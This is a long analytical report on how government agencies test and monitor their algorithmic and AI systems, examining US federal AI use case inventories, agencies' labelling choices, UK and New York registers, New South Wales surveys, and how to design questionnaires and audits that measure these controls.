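If the answer to any question was "yes" or in doubt, the city would have to do a full assessment of the algorithm's risks and the measures to reduce them. The welfare-fraud model would have needed one for its 500 decision trees alone. The questions are quick to answer, but the people answering them run the systems and may want to avoid the extra work. The third question could also cover almost anything a benefits office does, which would leave the city with too many full assessments. A later report by the city's audit office was considerably milder than the one from 2021, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, but this does not show that the three questions were responsible.

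An agency can guard against wrong answers by choosing some systems for deep review at random. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends this for checking whether researchers understand work done by AI. Auditors choose most targets themselves but pick a share at random to track trends. If a quarter of all items would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, provided failures are independent. Failures in government systems may not be independent, since several departments can use the same vendor's faulty product. An agency should therefore sample at random from each vendor's products as well as from each department.

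## Reporting the controls in public inventories

People outside an agency can rarely watch it carry out any of the four controls, so they depend on what it publishes. Most US federal agencies must publish an annual use case inventory, in which they describe their AI systems and answer set questions about them. OMB writes the questions and combines the answers into one file. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from publishing inventories.

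### How the questions changed

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) contained roughly one question about each control. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* reworded the questions on testing and monitoring and dropped the ones on code access and data documentation.

| | 2024 form | 2025 form |
|---|---|---|
| **Source code review** | Does the agency have access to the code? | No question on access; asks only whether the project includes custom-developed code |
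| **Data review** | Does documentation show how suitable the training and evaluation data are? | No question on documentation; asks for a description of the data |
| **Response probing** | Has the agency tested the system in operational or real-world environments? | Has anyone tested it before deployment? |
| **Output monitoring** | Is there a process to monitor performance and changes in its impact on rights or safety? | Is there a process to monitor for harm to performance, security, privacy and civil rights? |
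| **Uses that must answer on testing and monitoring** | Those labelled rights-impacting or safety-impacting | Those labelled high-impact and fully deployed |

In 2024, an agency could answer "yes" if it had access to the code, even if nobody had reviewed it. A "no" was more informative, because agency staff cannot review code they do not have. The inventory no longer shows how many systems run on code that the agency cannot read. The question about custom code does not supply this number, because an agency answers "yes" even if a vendor wrote the program for it and refuses to hand over the code.

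The 2025 inventory also no longer shows how many agencies have documentation of the training data. Agencies must now describe any data used to train or evaluate the model, while the 2024 form covered only data the agency owned. But an agency can write "publicly available text" without having checked anything. Neither form covers checks on live inputs, so an agency does not have to disclose that it would fail to notice a fault such as a broken payroll feed.

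The two years are hard to compare because the testing question changed. If the housing office had submitted invented applications in a test environment before launch and done nothing else, it could have answered "yes" in 2025 but not in 2024. The 2025 form also dropped a question about what the agency had done to detect differences in performance between demographic groups. On both forms, agencies report whether a monitoring process exists, and an office that stores its logs without reading them might say that one does.

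### What the 2024 answers showed

Agencies had no access to the source code of more than 100 AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety, according to Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems*. The percentage depends on the edition of the inventory. It is at least 44 per cent of the 227 such systems that MeriTalk reported when the 2024 inventory first came out, and at least 28 per cent of the 351 counted in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The share could be higher among systems for which agencies had to answer the question about source code, because some early-stage projects were exempt.

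Agencies could disclose more by answering in their own words than by answering "yes" or "no". For example, the Veterans Health Administration, which was acquiring an algorithm to predict chronic diseases, wrote that it was unclear how the company had obtained the veterans' medical records used to train it.

Agencies had little need to show in 2024 that they had met the risk management rules. MeriTalk reports that 206 of the first 227 systems received extensions of up to a year. Agencies most often asked for more time to complete independent evaluations, impact assessments and steps to reduce new risks.

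### Testing the 2025 count

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, of which agencies labelled 445 high-impact. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of OMB's file by a data website, counts how many of the 445 had each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
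| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

On these figures, agencies had established testing for 10 per cent of high-impact uses and monitoring for 9 per cent, and gave no information for 71 per cent. The website's introduction says that roughly seven in ten agencies gave no information, but the table counts uses, and one agency has almost half of them.

The percentages are also based on the wrong total, since only fully deployed uses had to answer. The tabulation does not divide the 445 uses by stage, but other sources give a minimum for the number deployed. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 94 deployed uses. It later moved four of them out of deployment and answered the questions for the other 90, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The same website's *The vendor field, exactly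 as agencies reported it* lists the 115 high-impact uses for which agencies named a vendor. Of these, 99 were deployed and at most two belonged to the VA.

Together these sources show at least 191 deployed high-impact uses. Even if all 45 uses with established testing were deployed, they would make up at most 24 per cent of that total. The limit for monitoring is 21 per cent. These percentages are more than double the original ones but still low. Brookings also counted only deployed uses and found that more than 85 per cent lacked some required information. Its measure is stricter because a use fails if a single safeguard is missing or still in progress.

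### Who left the answers blank

The vendor list includes the answer on appeals for each use, so readers can check whether agencies ignored the questions or were exempt from them. All but five or six of the 99 deployed uses had an answer. At least 13 of the 16 uses that were not deployed had none. Agencies other than the VA therefore seem to have answered in most cases where they were required to.

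Most of their answers were not reassuring. Of the 115 uses, 14 had an established appeal process and 56 had one "in progress". The Department of Justice accounted for 51 of those 56. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, that its monitoring was still in progress, and that the department described its inventory as incomplete. The vendor list covers only one safeguard, but the number of blanks is almost the same for every safeguard, which suggests that agencies either answered all the safeguard questions or skipped them all.

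Most of the blanks come from the VA, which had 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, partly because it runs hospitals. A VA spokesperson told Nextgov that a large proportion of its AI uses were medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (*VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI*, 2025). OMB's file has 128 answers on appeals, 96 of them in the vendor list, so at most 34 can be the VA's and at least 181 of its uses are blank. The VA probably left all 215 blank, because FedScoop described the safeguard sections as new in the revised inventory the department uploaded in April 2026.

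On that assumption, the 318 blank answers on testing divide roughly as the table below shows. The table also assumes that the Department of Energy answered only for its two deployed uses, because all seven of its undeployed uses in the vendor list had blank answers on appeals.

| High-impact uses with no answer on testing | Number | Was an answer required? |
|---|---|---|
| VA, not fully deployed | 121 | No |
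| VA, deployed | 94 | Yes; the VA later answered for 90 and moved four out of deployment |
| Energy, not fully deployed | 27 | No |
| All other agencies | 76 | For some of them |
| **Total** | **318** | |

At least 148 of the 318 blanks were therefore probably allowed, and the VA dealt with another 94 in April. OMB published its file on 14 April, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), but the file evidently missed some of that month's revisions. Two Energy tools still have the high-impact label in the vendor list, although the department had removed it. The count of 318 mostly reflects exempt projects and one agency's late paperwork, so it is poor evidence that agencies failed to test their systems. However, the VA's later answers do not prove that it tested its own systems well.

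Blank fields elsewhere in the inventory appear to have inflated a published count of AI uses. Global Government Forum reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses. The tabulation shows 1,040 deployed and 440 in pilots, a total of 1,480. The difference of 338 equals the number of uses with no stage recorded, so the higher figure appears to count every blank as deployed or piloted.

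### Avoiding the questions through labels

An agency answers the questions on testing and monitoring only if it labels a use high-impact. In 2025, agencies separately listed 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but that the agencies decided were not. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, many agencies explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge because AI usually informs a person's decision. Friedler said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

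Agencies have applied the test inconsistently. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) excluded uses from the high-impact category when their output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labelled similar uses high-impact. Two offices in the Department of Justice listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one labelled it high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services labelled only 2 of its 447 uses high-impact.

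The change of rules had a smaller effect than these examples suggest. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across the two years. Agencies kept the label on 175 of those they had flagged in 2024 and removed it from 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. They added it to eight others. The comparison leaves out any use whose name changed.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) shows what a missing label can mean in practice. The VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they can use with patient information. Inspectors looked at an application where staff shared prompts and found that 79 of the 135 prompts were clinical. Staff most often used such prompts to draft clinical notes and summarise patients' care.

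VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and did not identify them as needing the minimum safeguards. But the department labelled Ambient AI Scribe high-impact, so it had to test the scribe before deployment. It did not have to test the chat tools, even when they produced the same kind of clinical notes. The inspectors also found no way to measure how widely staff used the chat tools for clinical work or to trace which notes AI had written. The VA has agreed to their recommendation to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact.

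### Labels and answers that disappeared

Around 3 April 2026, the deadline for meeting the minimum practices, the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from its only two deployed uses with that label, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed it from a records management system. These may have been sensible corrections, since an office assistant in a laboratory is seldom used to make decisions about people's rights. But a reader who sees only the new list cannot tell a correction from an attempt to avoid the rules.

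The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a tool that verifies travellers' identities on their own devices without giving a reason, and deleted its answers on safeguards. The vendor list, which uses the earlier data, shows an established appeal process for that tool, one of only 16 in the whole government.

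ICE reclassified its licence plate reader from deployed back to pilot, also without explanation, and deleted answers that had all been "in progress". Limited pilots are exempt, but the department said this tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

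Some changes made the inventory more accurate. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified one screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. The Department of Homeland Security removed the high-impact label from a visa database because, it said, the database worked only as an advanced search function. Readers could judge each change if the inventory recorded the old label, the new label, the date and the reason.

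### Complete answers can still be wrong

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined the inventories for the 2022 fiscal year and found that five agencies had given comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as a missing stage of development, and two had listed uses they later decided were not AI. GAO was checking whether the inventories were accurate and complete, which would not show whether an agency had tested its systems.

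Later inventories have more detail but similar problems. Brookings learned from interviews that some agencies listed statistical programming languages as AI uses and others did not. Several agencies still assigned no fixed identification numbers to their uses, so readers cannot track a system if its name changes.

An agency can also describe its progress more favourably to the press than in its inventory. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails in place. Its updated inventory listed the monitoring procedures as in progress and showed no completed independent review.

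Even a precise result can be hard to interpret. The VA reports that a tool for filling in memoranda on veterans' toxic exposure is 98.12 per cent accurate and has helped with more than 181,000 forms, according to Military Times. If 98.12 per cent of forms had no mistakes, about 3,400 had at least one. If the figure is instead the share of individual answers that were correct, many more forms could contain a mistake. Readers also need to know who checked the forms, how they chose them and whether the tool has changed since. GAO officials told Military Times that oversight needs a paper trail that an independent third party can follow.

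### Registers in the UK and New York State

The UK government publishes transparency records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. These records rely much more on written descriptions than the US form does. For data review, the template includes questions about the data used to develop a system and the data it processes in use, so it covers inputs that the US form omits. A department can report test results under model performance and describe its monitoring under maintenance. A record can link to source code, but the template has no question about whether anyone outside the development team has reviewed it.

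A UK department can therefore give evidence on most of the controls, but it can also write only general assurances. The UK records are better for studying a single system, but their free text is harder to count than the yes/no answers in the US inventory, which makes the inventory more useful for comparing hundreds of systems.

New York State's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025) covers systems that directly affect the public. It lists each system's agency, vendor, product, main AI capability and purpose, but has no field for any of the four controls. A resident can use it to find out that a system exists and whom to ask about it, but has to request the test results from the agency.

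### A model entry

To let a reader judge a control, a public entry needs the same details as any usable record of a review, plus the result and what the agency did about any faults. The housing office could report its response probing like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The system gives the score that the law and office policy require |
| Who did it | Two caseworkers from the appeals team, employed by the office, who had no part in building the system |
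| Version | Program 2.3, with the flag threshold set at 20 |
| Date | 9–13 March 2026 |
| Method | The caseworkers drew 300 applications at random from the 2,500 received between December and February. They worked out the correct scores by hand before running the cases in a test environment. A score more than one point off counted as wrong. |
| Result | Six of 300 were wrong, or 2 per cent (plausible range 0.7 to 4.3 per cent). All six applicants were missing from the payroll register. |
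| Action | The office corrected the program in version 2.4 on 20 March. It reran the past year's applications, found 190 wrong scores and wrote to those applicants. |
| Retest | 300 new random cases on version 2.4, 23–27 March: none wrong, so the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent |
| Not tested | Whether the payroll figures are correct, and what caseworkers do with the scores |
| Evidence | A summary is public; the office keeps the cases and responses for auditors |
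| Next test | September 2026, or before any new version goes live |

On the federal form, the office would report all of this as a single "yes" to the question on pre-deployment testing, and only if it had done the work before launch. An office that had tried three applications and written nothing down could also answer "yes".

Entries for the other controls would report a different method and result. For source code review, the office would list the files the reviewer read and state whether the reviewed program matched the live one. For data review, it would give the years and sources of the records and the number checked by hand. For output monitoring, it would give the period covered, the number of unflagged files that staff examined, the errors they found and any alarms. If the office has not carried out a control, it should state this in the entry and give the reason, such as a vendor's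 refusal to share its code.

The office can withhold the test cases, but it should keep earlier entries online when it adds a new one and give each system a permanent number. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) already shows the dates of its first release and later files. If the office also kept the old files and listed what had changed, readers could see whether it had removed a label or an answer just before a deadline.

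## Measuring the controls by survey

Where no law requires public bodies to list their automated systems, researchers have to ask them which controls they carry out. In New South Wales, for example, state agencies and councils had no duty to report their automated systems in 2023, when the state's ombudsman commissioned a study to map those systems.

No published survey of public bodies appears to include separate questions on source code review, data review, response probing and output monitoring. More broadly, Dhanorkar and colleagues say that most research on human oversight of AI either tests people on artificial tasks or is purely conceptual, so it provides little evidence of what happens at work.

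Three surveys come closest to measuring these controls. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked officials in New South Wales about individual systems. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (Young, 2025) presents a poll of US state and local government employees for the MissionSquare Research Institute. GovExec's *From Adoption to Accountability* summarises a March 2026 survey of US federal technology executives.

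| | Weatherall and colleagues | Young | GovExec |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers** | Forms about 26 systems | 2,000 employees | More than 200 executives |
| **Source code review** | Can the agency get access to the system's design? | No published result | No published result |
| **Data review** | Where do the inputs come from? | No published result | No published result |
| **Response probing** | Has anyone tested for accuracy before deployment? | No published result | Is there a policy on testing before deployment? |
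| **Output monitoring** | Has anyone tested for accuracy or analysed complaints since roll-out? | How often do staff review AI-generated content? | Is there a framework for continuous monitoring? |

### Twenty-six systems in New South Wales

Weatherall and colleagues ran two surveys between May and September 2023. In the first, they asked 206 state bodies and all 128 councils to list their automated systems, including simple rule-based ones. Those that replied reported 213 systems. For the second, a longer questionnaire, the researchers picked 54 of these, favouring systems that contribute to legally binding decisions or affect vulnerable people. They received answers about 26, and warn that these systems do not represent the state as a whole.

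Respondents ticked which of 11 kinds of testing, auditing and assessment had taken place, and at what stage. About 23 systems had answers, including these:

| | Before deployment | During roll-out | Since roll-out | No stage ticked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for accuracy | 20 | 17 | 17 | 1 |
| Internal legal advice | 11 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Analysis of complaints and review requests | 4 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
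| External auditing | 2 | 2 | 3 | 18 |

The questionnaire did not define an accuracy test, which makes the accuracy figures less reassuring than they look. An official could have ticked the box after submitting 300 test cases or after watching the vendor's demonstration. The answers about the period since roll-out come closest to measuring output monitoring, but some may come from agencies that only reran old test cases.

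Weatherall and colleagues suggest the results may point to a "set and forget" approach, because most kinds of testing were more common before deployment than after. The evidence from accuracy testing is thin, because the number fell only from 20 to 17 and one of the systems was not yet in use. Privacy assessments fell further, from 10 to 4, but an agency would normally do most of that work before launch.

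The survey also asked whether agencies could access a system's algorithmic design to investigate specific decisions. Of the 17 systems that outside vendors had helped build, agencies had access to the design of 11 and needed the provider's consent for another three. Contracts prevented access to two, a licence plate reader and a drug court database, and one respondent was unsure. As with the 2024 US inventory question, access does not mean that anyone reviewed the code, and "algorithmic design" could mean just a flow chart.

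The questions on data covered where the inputs came from and whether they included traits such as age or disability, but not whether anyone had checked the inputs for errors.

### Where the 28 per cent comes from

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,000 US state and local employees online for MissionSquare from 3 to 6 January 2025. It asked them, "To what extent is AI-generated content overseen or reviewed by staff?" Fifteen per cent answered "always", 27 per cent "most of the time", 29 per cent "sometimes", 18 per cent "rarely" and 10 per cent "never". In total, 28 per cent said staff rarely or never reviewed AI results. In *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace*, an interview published by ICMA, an association of local government managers, Young said it would be concerning if such unreviewed results reached a city council.

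It is unclear how many of these employees had anything to review. In the same poll, 54 per cent said they did not use AI tools in their work, and 31 per cent said their work had no such tools. The published answers to the review question do not include "don't know" or "not applicable". If everyone had to choose from the five options, some may have answered "never" because they had no AI content to review, and others may have guessed.

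The survey also provides little evidence about decisions on benefits or policing, because 42 per cent of respondents worked in primary and secondary schools. The most common use of AI was writing, reported by 25 per cent, while 14 per cent reported data analysis and prediction. Much of the unreviewed content may therefore have been routine drafts. Even an answer of "always" shows only that staff looked at the output, and they could still have missed mistakes.

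The report's summary says 28 per cent of employees had employers who had also trained them to use AI, but the chart shows 38 per cent, so anyone quoting the report should check its charts.

### Federal executives and AI agents

The federal survey was about AI agents. GovExec's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* reports that Market Connections, a research firm that GovExec owns, conducted it for the software company ServiceNow. ServiceNow promotes a single "AI control tower" for enforcing policies, and the white paper concludes that agencies should combine their oversight on a single platform. ServiceNow therefore benefits if agencies appear to have too little oversight. That is a reason to look closely at the survey's questions, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

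Thirty per cent of respondents had a framework for continuous monitoring, 20 per cent had policies for testing before deployment or for general use of agents, and 6 per cent had a framework for governing vendors. Yet 89 per cent said they required logs and audit trails for all AI actions. The monitoring and logging figures can both be right if many agencies keep logs without a plan for reading them.

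Some other answers are harder to reconcile. Only 8 per cent had a framework for responding to incidents, but 79 per cent relied on structured reviews after incidents and 84 per cent had documented policies for escalating problems. Fewer than half of the respondents had an agent in a pilot or in use, so many must have been describing rules for agents they did not yet run, or for other kinds of AI.

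The survey measured agencies' documentation more than their practices. Whether an agency has a written policy does not establish how thoroughly, if at all, it tests an agent.

### Who answers, and for what

GovExec refers to percentages "of agencies", but individual executives gave the answers, and several may work for the same agency. The choice of unit can change a result a great deal. In New South Wales, 14 councils reported 77 systems, 46 of them in five metropolitan councils. If those five tested every system and the other nine tested none, 36 per cent of the councils would test their systems, but 60 per cent of the systems would be tested. A survey of employees would give a third figure, because councils with more staff would count for more.

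The number of systems is uncertain because some New South Wales bodies listed a whole platform as one system, while others listed each tool separately. If an agency gives one answer for all its systems, a "yes" may be true only of the best-tested one.

The person who answers a survey for a whole government may not know what its staff do. In a 2024 survey by ICMA, chief administrators or their deputies gave the vast majority of the 635 responses. Staff within an agency may also disagree, and a survey that collects one response per agency hides that disagreement. *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), a study of decision-making in public agencies, describes leaders and frontline workers with conflicting views on whether AI tools were valid or useful.

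Vendors' checks can inflate the results. The New South Wales questionnaire asked which tests had "occurred", not who had done them, so an agency could tick "testing for accuracy" because its vendor had sent a test report. The answers therefore don't show how much testing the agencies did themselves. Weatherall and colleagues infer from the low numbers for external audits and external legal advice that agencies did their testing internally, but a vendor's own test is not an external audit.

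The same question had no "don't know" option. The last column of the results table above counts everyone who ticked no stage, and the researchers acknowledge that this includes people who did not know or overlooked the item. The 18 systems counted as having no external audit may include some that were audited before the respondent joined the agency.

Survey results that include unsure answers are better reported as a range. In Young's poll, 35 per cent of employees said their department had policies that prohibited or limited AI tools, 50 per cent said it did not and 15 per cent were not sure. If everyone who gave a definite answer was right, between 35 and 50 per cent worked under such a policy. Dropping the unsure answers would give a single figure of 41 per cent, which looks more precise but is accurate only if such policies are equally common among the unsure employees and the rest.

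People also tend to give answers that make them or their employer look good. Executives can agree that oversight is "essential", as 77 per cent did in the federal survey, without doing anything about it. In New South Wales, state officials knew that the researchers would name their organisations and report the results to Parliament, which gave them a reason to describe their testing generously. A small-city administrator who answered a University of Maryland survey complained of "lip service towards accountability for AI outputs" among people promoting AI in local government. That is one person's opinion, but questions about commitment or principles are easy to answer with lip service.

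Vague questions make survey results harder to interpret. Cities for Digital Rights, a network of cities, found that 31 per cent of respondents to its survey had a review process for data ethics. A city could say yes because a committee approves projects, even if nobody on the committee has examined the data.

### The councils that did not reply

Of the 128 councils in New South Wales, 35 answered the first survey. Fourteen of them, or 40 per cent, used automated systems or planned to within three years. So did 46 of the 77 state bodies that responded, according to IDM's *NSW State and Local Governments on Automation Overdrive*.

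If the 35 councils were a random sample, the share among all 128 would probably lie between about 26 and 54 per cent. But councils decided for themselves whether to reply, and 93 did not. Without any assumption about those 93, the lowest possible share is the one in which none of them uses or plans such a system, and the highest is the one in which all of them do:

lowest = 14 ÷ 128 = 11 per cent

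highest = (14 + 93) ÷ 128 = 84 per cent

The gap between these limits is 73 percentage points, the same as the share of councils that did not reply. A larger survey with the same response rate would have an equally wide gap. The researchers would have needed answers from at least 116 councils to narrow the gap to 10 points.

They can reach a narrower estimate by making an assumption about the missing councils:

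| Assumption about the 93 councils | Councils that use or plan such systems | Share of all 128 |
|---|---|---|
| None of them does | 14 | 11% |
| Half as common as among those that replied | 33 | 25% |
| As common as among replying councils of the same type | 48 | 37% |
| As common as among all that replied | 51 | 40% |
| All of them do | 107 | 84% |

The third assumption corrects for the mix of council types. Five of the six metropolitan councils that replied used or planned automated systems, compared with one of the 13 from the two rural categories. The correction makes little difference because metropolitan and rural councils replied at similar rates.

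It cannot correct for differences within each type. Weatherall and colleagues note that councils quick to adopt new technology may have been more willing to reply, which would make the true share lower than 40 per cent. But councils with many systems might have found the form too much work. The researchers also list staff changes, an election and a government restructuring as ordinary reasons for not answering.

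The researchers had already telephoned every council. A future survey could concentrate on a random sample of those that do not reply. If researchers pursued 20 of the 93 until all had answered, and 6 said yes, the estimate for all 128 councils would be (14 + 0.3 × 93) ÷ 128, or 33 per cent, with a plausible range of about 20 to 50 per cent. Those 20 answers would narrow the gap between the low and high estimates from 73 percentage points to 30. The gap would be wider if some of the 20 still refused.

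Non-response affects questions about the controls in the same way. The researchers chose 54 systems for the second New South Wales survey but got answers about accuracy testing after roll-out for only 23. Of those 23, 17 (74 per cent) had been tested. Depending on the systems without answers, the share of all 54 could be anywhere from 31 to 89 per cent.

An ombudsman or auditor with legal powers can compel answers, but mandatory answers can still be wrong, as GAO found with the US inventories.

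### A questionnaire with one item per control

The form below covers one system already in use. For each question, the respondent ticks all that apply: *our own staff*, *the vendor*, *an independent outsider*, *nobody* or *don't know*. Question 2a has an extra option for systems with no trained model.

| Control | Question | Record to name or attach |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Source code review** | For the version now in use, who has read the code and settings and compared them with the law or policy they apply? | The findings, with the version and any parts the reviewer could not see |
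| **2a. Data review: training data** | For the version now in use, who has examined individual records that the model learned from? | The sources and years of the data, the number of records examined and the result |
| **2b. Data review: live inputs** | In the past three months, who has checked the data that the system receives? | The latest check and what happened to any entries that failed |
| **3. Response probing** | For the version now in use, who has submitted test cases after writing down the correct responses? | The cases, the expected responses and the actual ones |
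| **4. Output monitoring** | In the past three months, who has checked whether a sample of real outputs was right? | How they chose the sample, the number checked, the errors and any action taken |

The questions ask who did the work so that an agency cannot count a vendor's test as its own. They describe particular acts because officials may use words such as "testing" and "monitoring" differently. A vendor's demonstration does not count as response probing because nobody wrote down the correct responses beforehand. Storing logs does not count as output monitoring.

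The time limits prevent a respondent from claiming credit for old work. An agency that tested version 1 in 2023 and now runs version 3 has to answer "nobody" to question 3 unless it tested again.

For output monitoring, the record should also state who can scrutinise the results and what result would trigger action. Yorke recommends recording both, and who justifies the assessment.

One person can seldom answer every question. Weatherall and colleagues encouraged agencies to have the relevant staff complete the form together. That reduces "don't know" answers, but junior staff may hesitate to contradict a manager in the room. Researchers could instead send each question to the person most likely to have done the work, and ask for that person's role. They should first test the form on a few agencies, as the New South Wales team did with two.

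Researchers can encourage candid answers by promising to publish only totals. They should also count "don't know" separately and report each result as a range, as with the policy question in Young's poll.

### Checking the answers against documents

Asking for documents makes the form slower to complete and may reduce the response rate. Researchers can limit the burden by asking everyone for the title and date of each record, then asking a random sample of respondents for the records themselves. If researchers announce this at the start, respondents know that someone may check a false "yes".

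Suppose agencies return forms on 200 systems and say that their own staff have probed 120 of them. The researchers ask for the records on 30 of those 120, chosen at random. Two people read each set of records without seeing the other's verdict. For 18 systems, the records contain test cases, expected responses and results for the current version. For another 8, they describe a demonstration or an older version. For the remaining 4, the agencies send nothing.

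The records confirm 60 per cent of the claims in the sample. Applying that rate to all 120 claims gives 72 systems, so the documented rate is 36 per cent, compared with the 60 per cent that agencies reported. With only 30 records, the plausible range is about 24 to 46 per cent. The four agencies that sent nothing may have done the tests and lost the files, so the result measures only documented probing. The researchers should also check some "nobody" and "don't know" answers, because a predecessor may have run a test the respondent doesn't know about.

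A review log is better evidence than a policy that staff check outputs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a declaration of human oversight does not prove that oversight takes place. It recommends examining how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, their reasons and the time they spend. If a log shows 500 approvals at four seconds each, nobody read the files. Reviewers with a high correction rate may be changing correct outputs, so researchers also need to read some of the cases.

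Public documents are easier to obtain but much less useful for this purpose. Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Desktop Review of Documented AI or ADM Use within AIGs and PMPs* (2025) describes a search of documents from 119 public bodies, which the commission chose partly because of signs that they might use AI or automated decisions. Only 3 per cent of the bodies mentioned such systems directly in the guides that explain their work to the public, and another 1 per cent did so indirectly. None explained in its guide or privacy plan how the systems affected people. A researcher who assumed that bodies use AI only if their documents mention it would conclude that almost none of these bodies used it.

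Weatherall and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared their first survey with agency websites, annual reports and purchasing records. They could match only 12 to 18 per cent of the systems officials had reported. The documents also contained many possible systems missing from the survey. When the researchers asked the state's education portfolio about nine of these, it replied that none was an automated decision system. The researchers thought one of the nine, which automated absence reports and translations for parents, could fall within their definition. The mismatch came partly from different ideas of what to count, so a survey needs examples of what to include.

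*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) proposes supplementing surveys by detecting AI-written text in government publications. This might reveal that an agency uses a language model despite reporting in a survey that it does not. Researchers would still need the agency's internal records to find out whether anyone had checked the text.
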